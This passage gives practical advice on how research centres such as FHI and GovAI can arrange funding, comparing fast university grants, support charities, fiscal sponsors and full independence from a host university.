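A fast grant to the university is a good choice when the researchers already work there and the funder's decision is the main delay. It does little for a centre under a hiring freeze. If the university also forbids fundraising, as Oxford did with FHI, the centre cannot seek such a grant.

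A support charity is most useful for small purchases, short contracts and part-time help, where the university's approvals take longer than the work. It can also keep a project going through a freeze if the host lets the charity's staff work there. The centre should arrange this before it has an urgent deadline, and use the university for permanent posts.

A fiscal sponsor makes more sense for a team that has a budget of at least $100,000 a year and either has no suitable university department or wants to test whether it can survive outside one. The sponsor can often accept the project within weeks, and the team can later close down or join a university without dissolving an organisation of its own.

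Full independence is worth the trouble when a centre has several years of funding from more than one donor, enough staff to run its own finances, and a disagreement with its university that better administration would not solve. Becoming independent is a slow way to start a single study. GovAI had an established team, well-known researchers and a nearby sponsor when it left Oxford. A centre that waits until most of its researchers have gone will find it much harder to raise money for the move.
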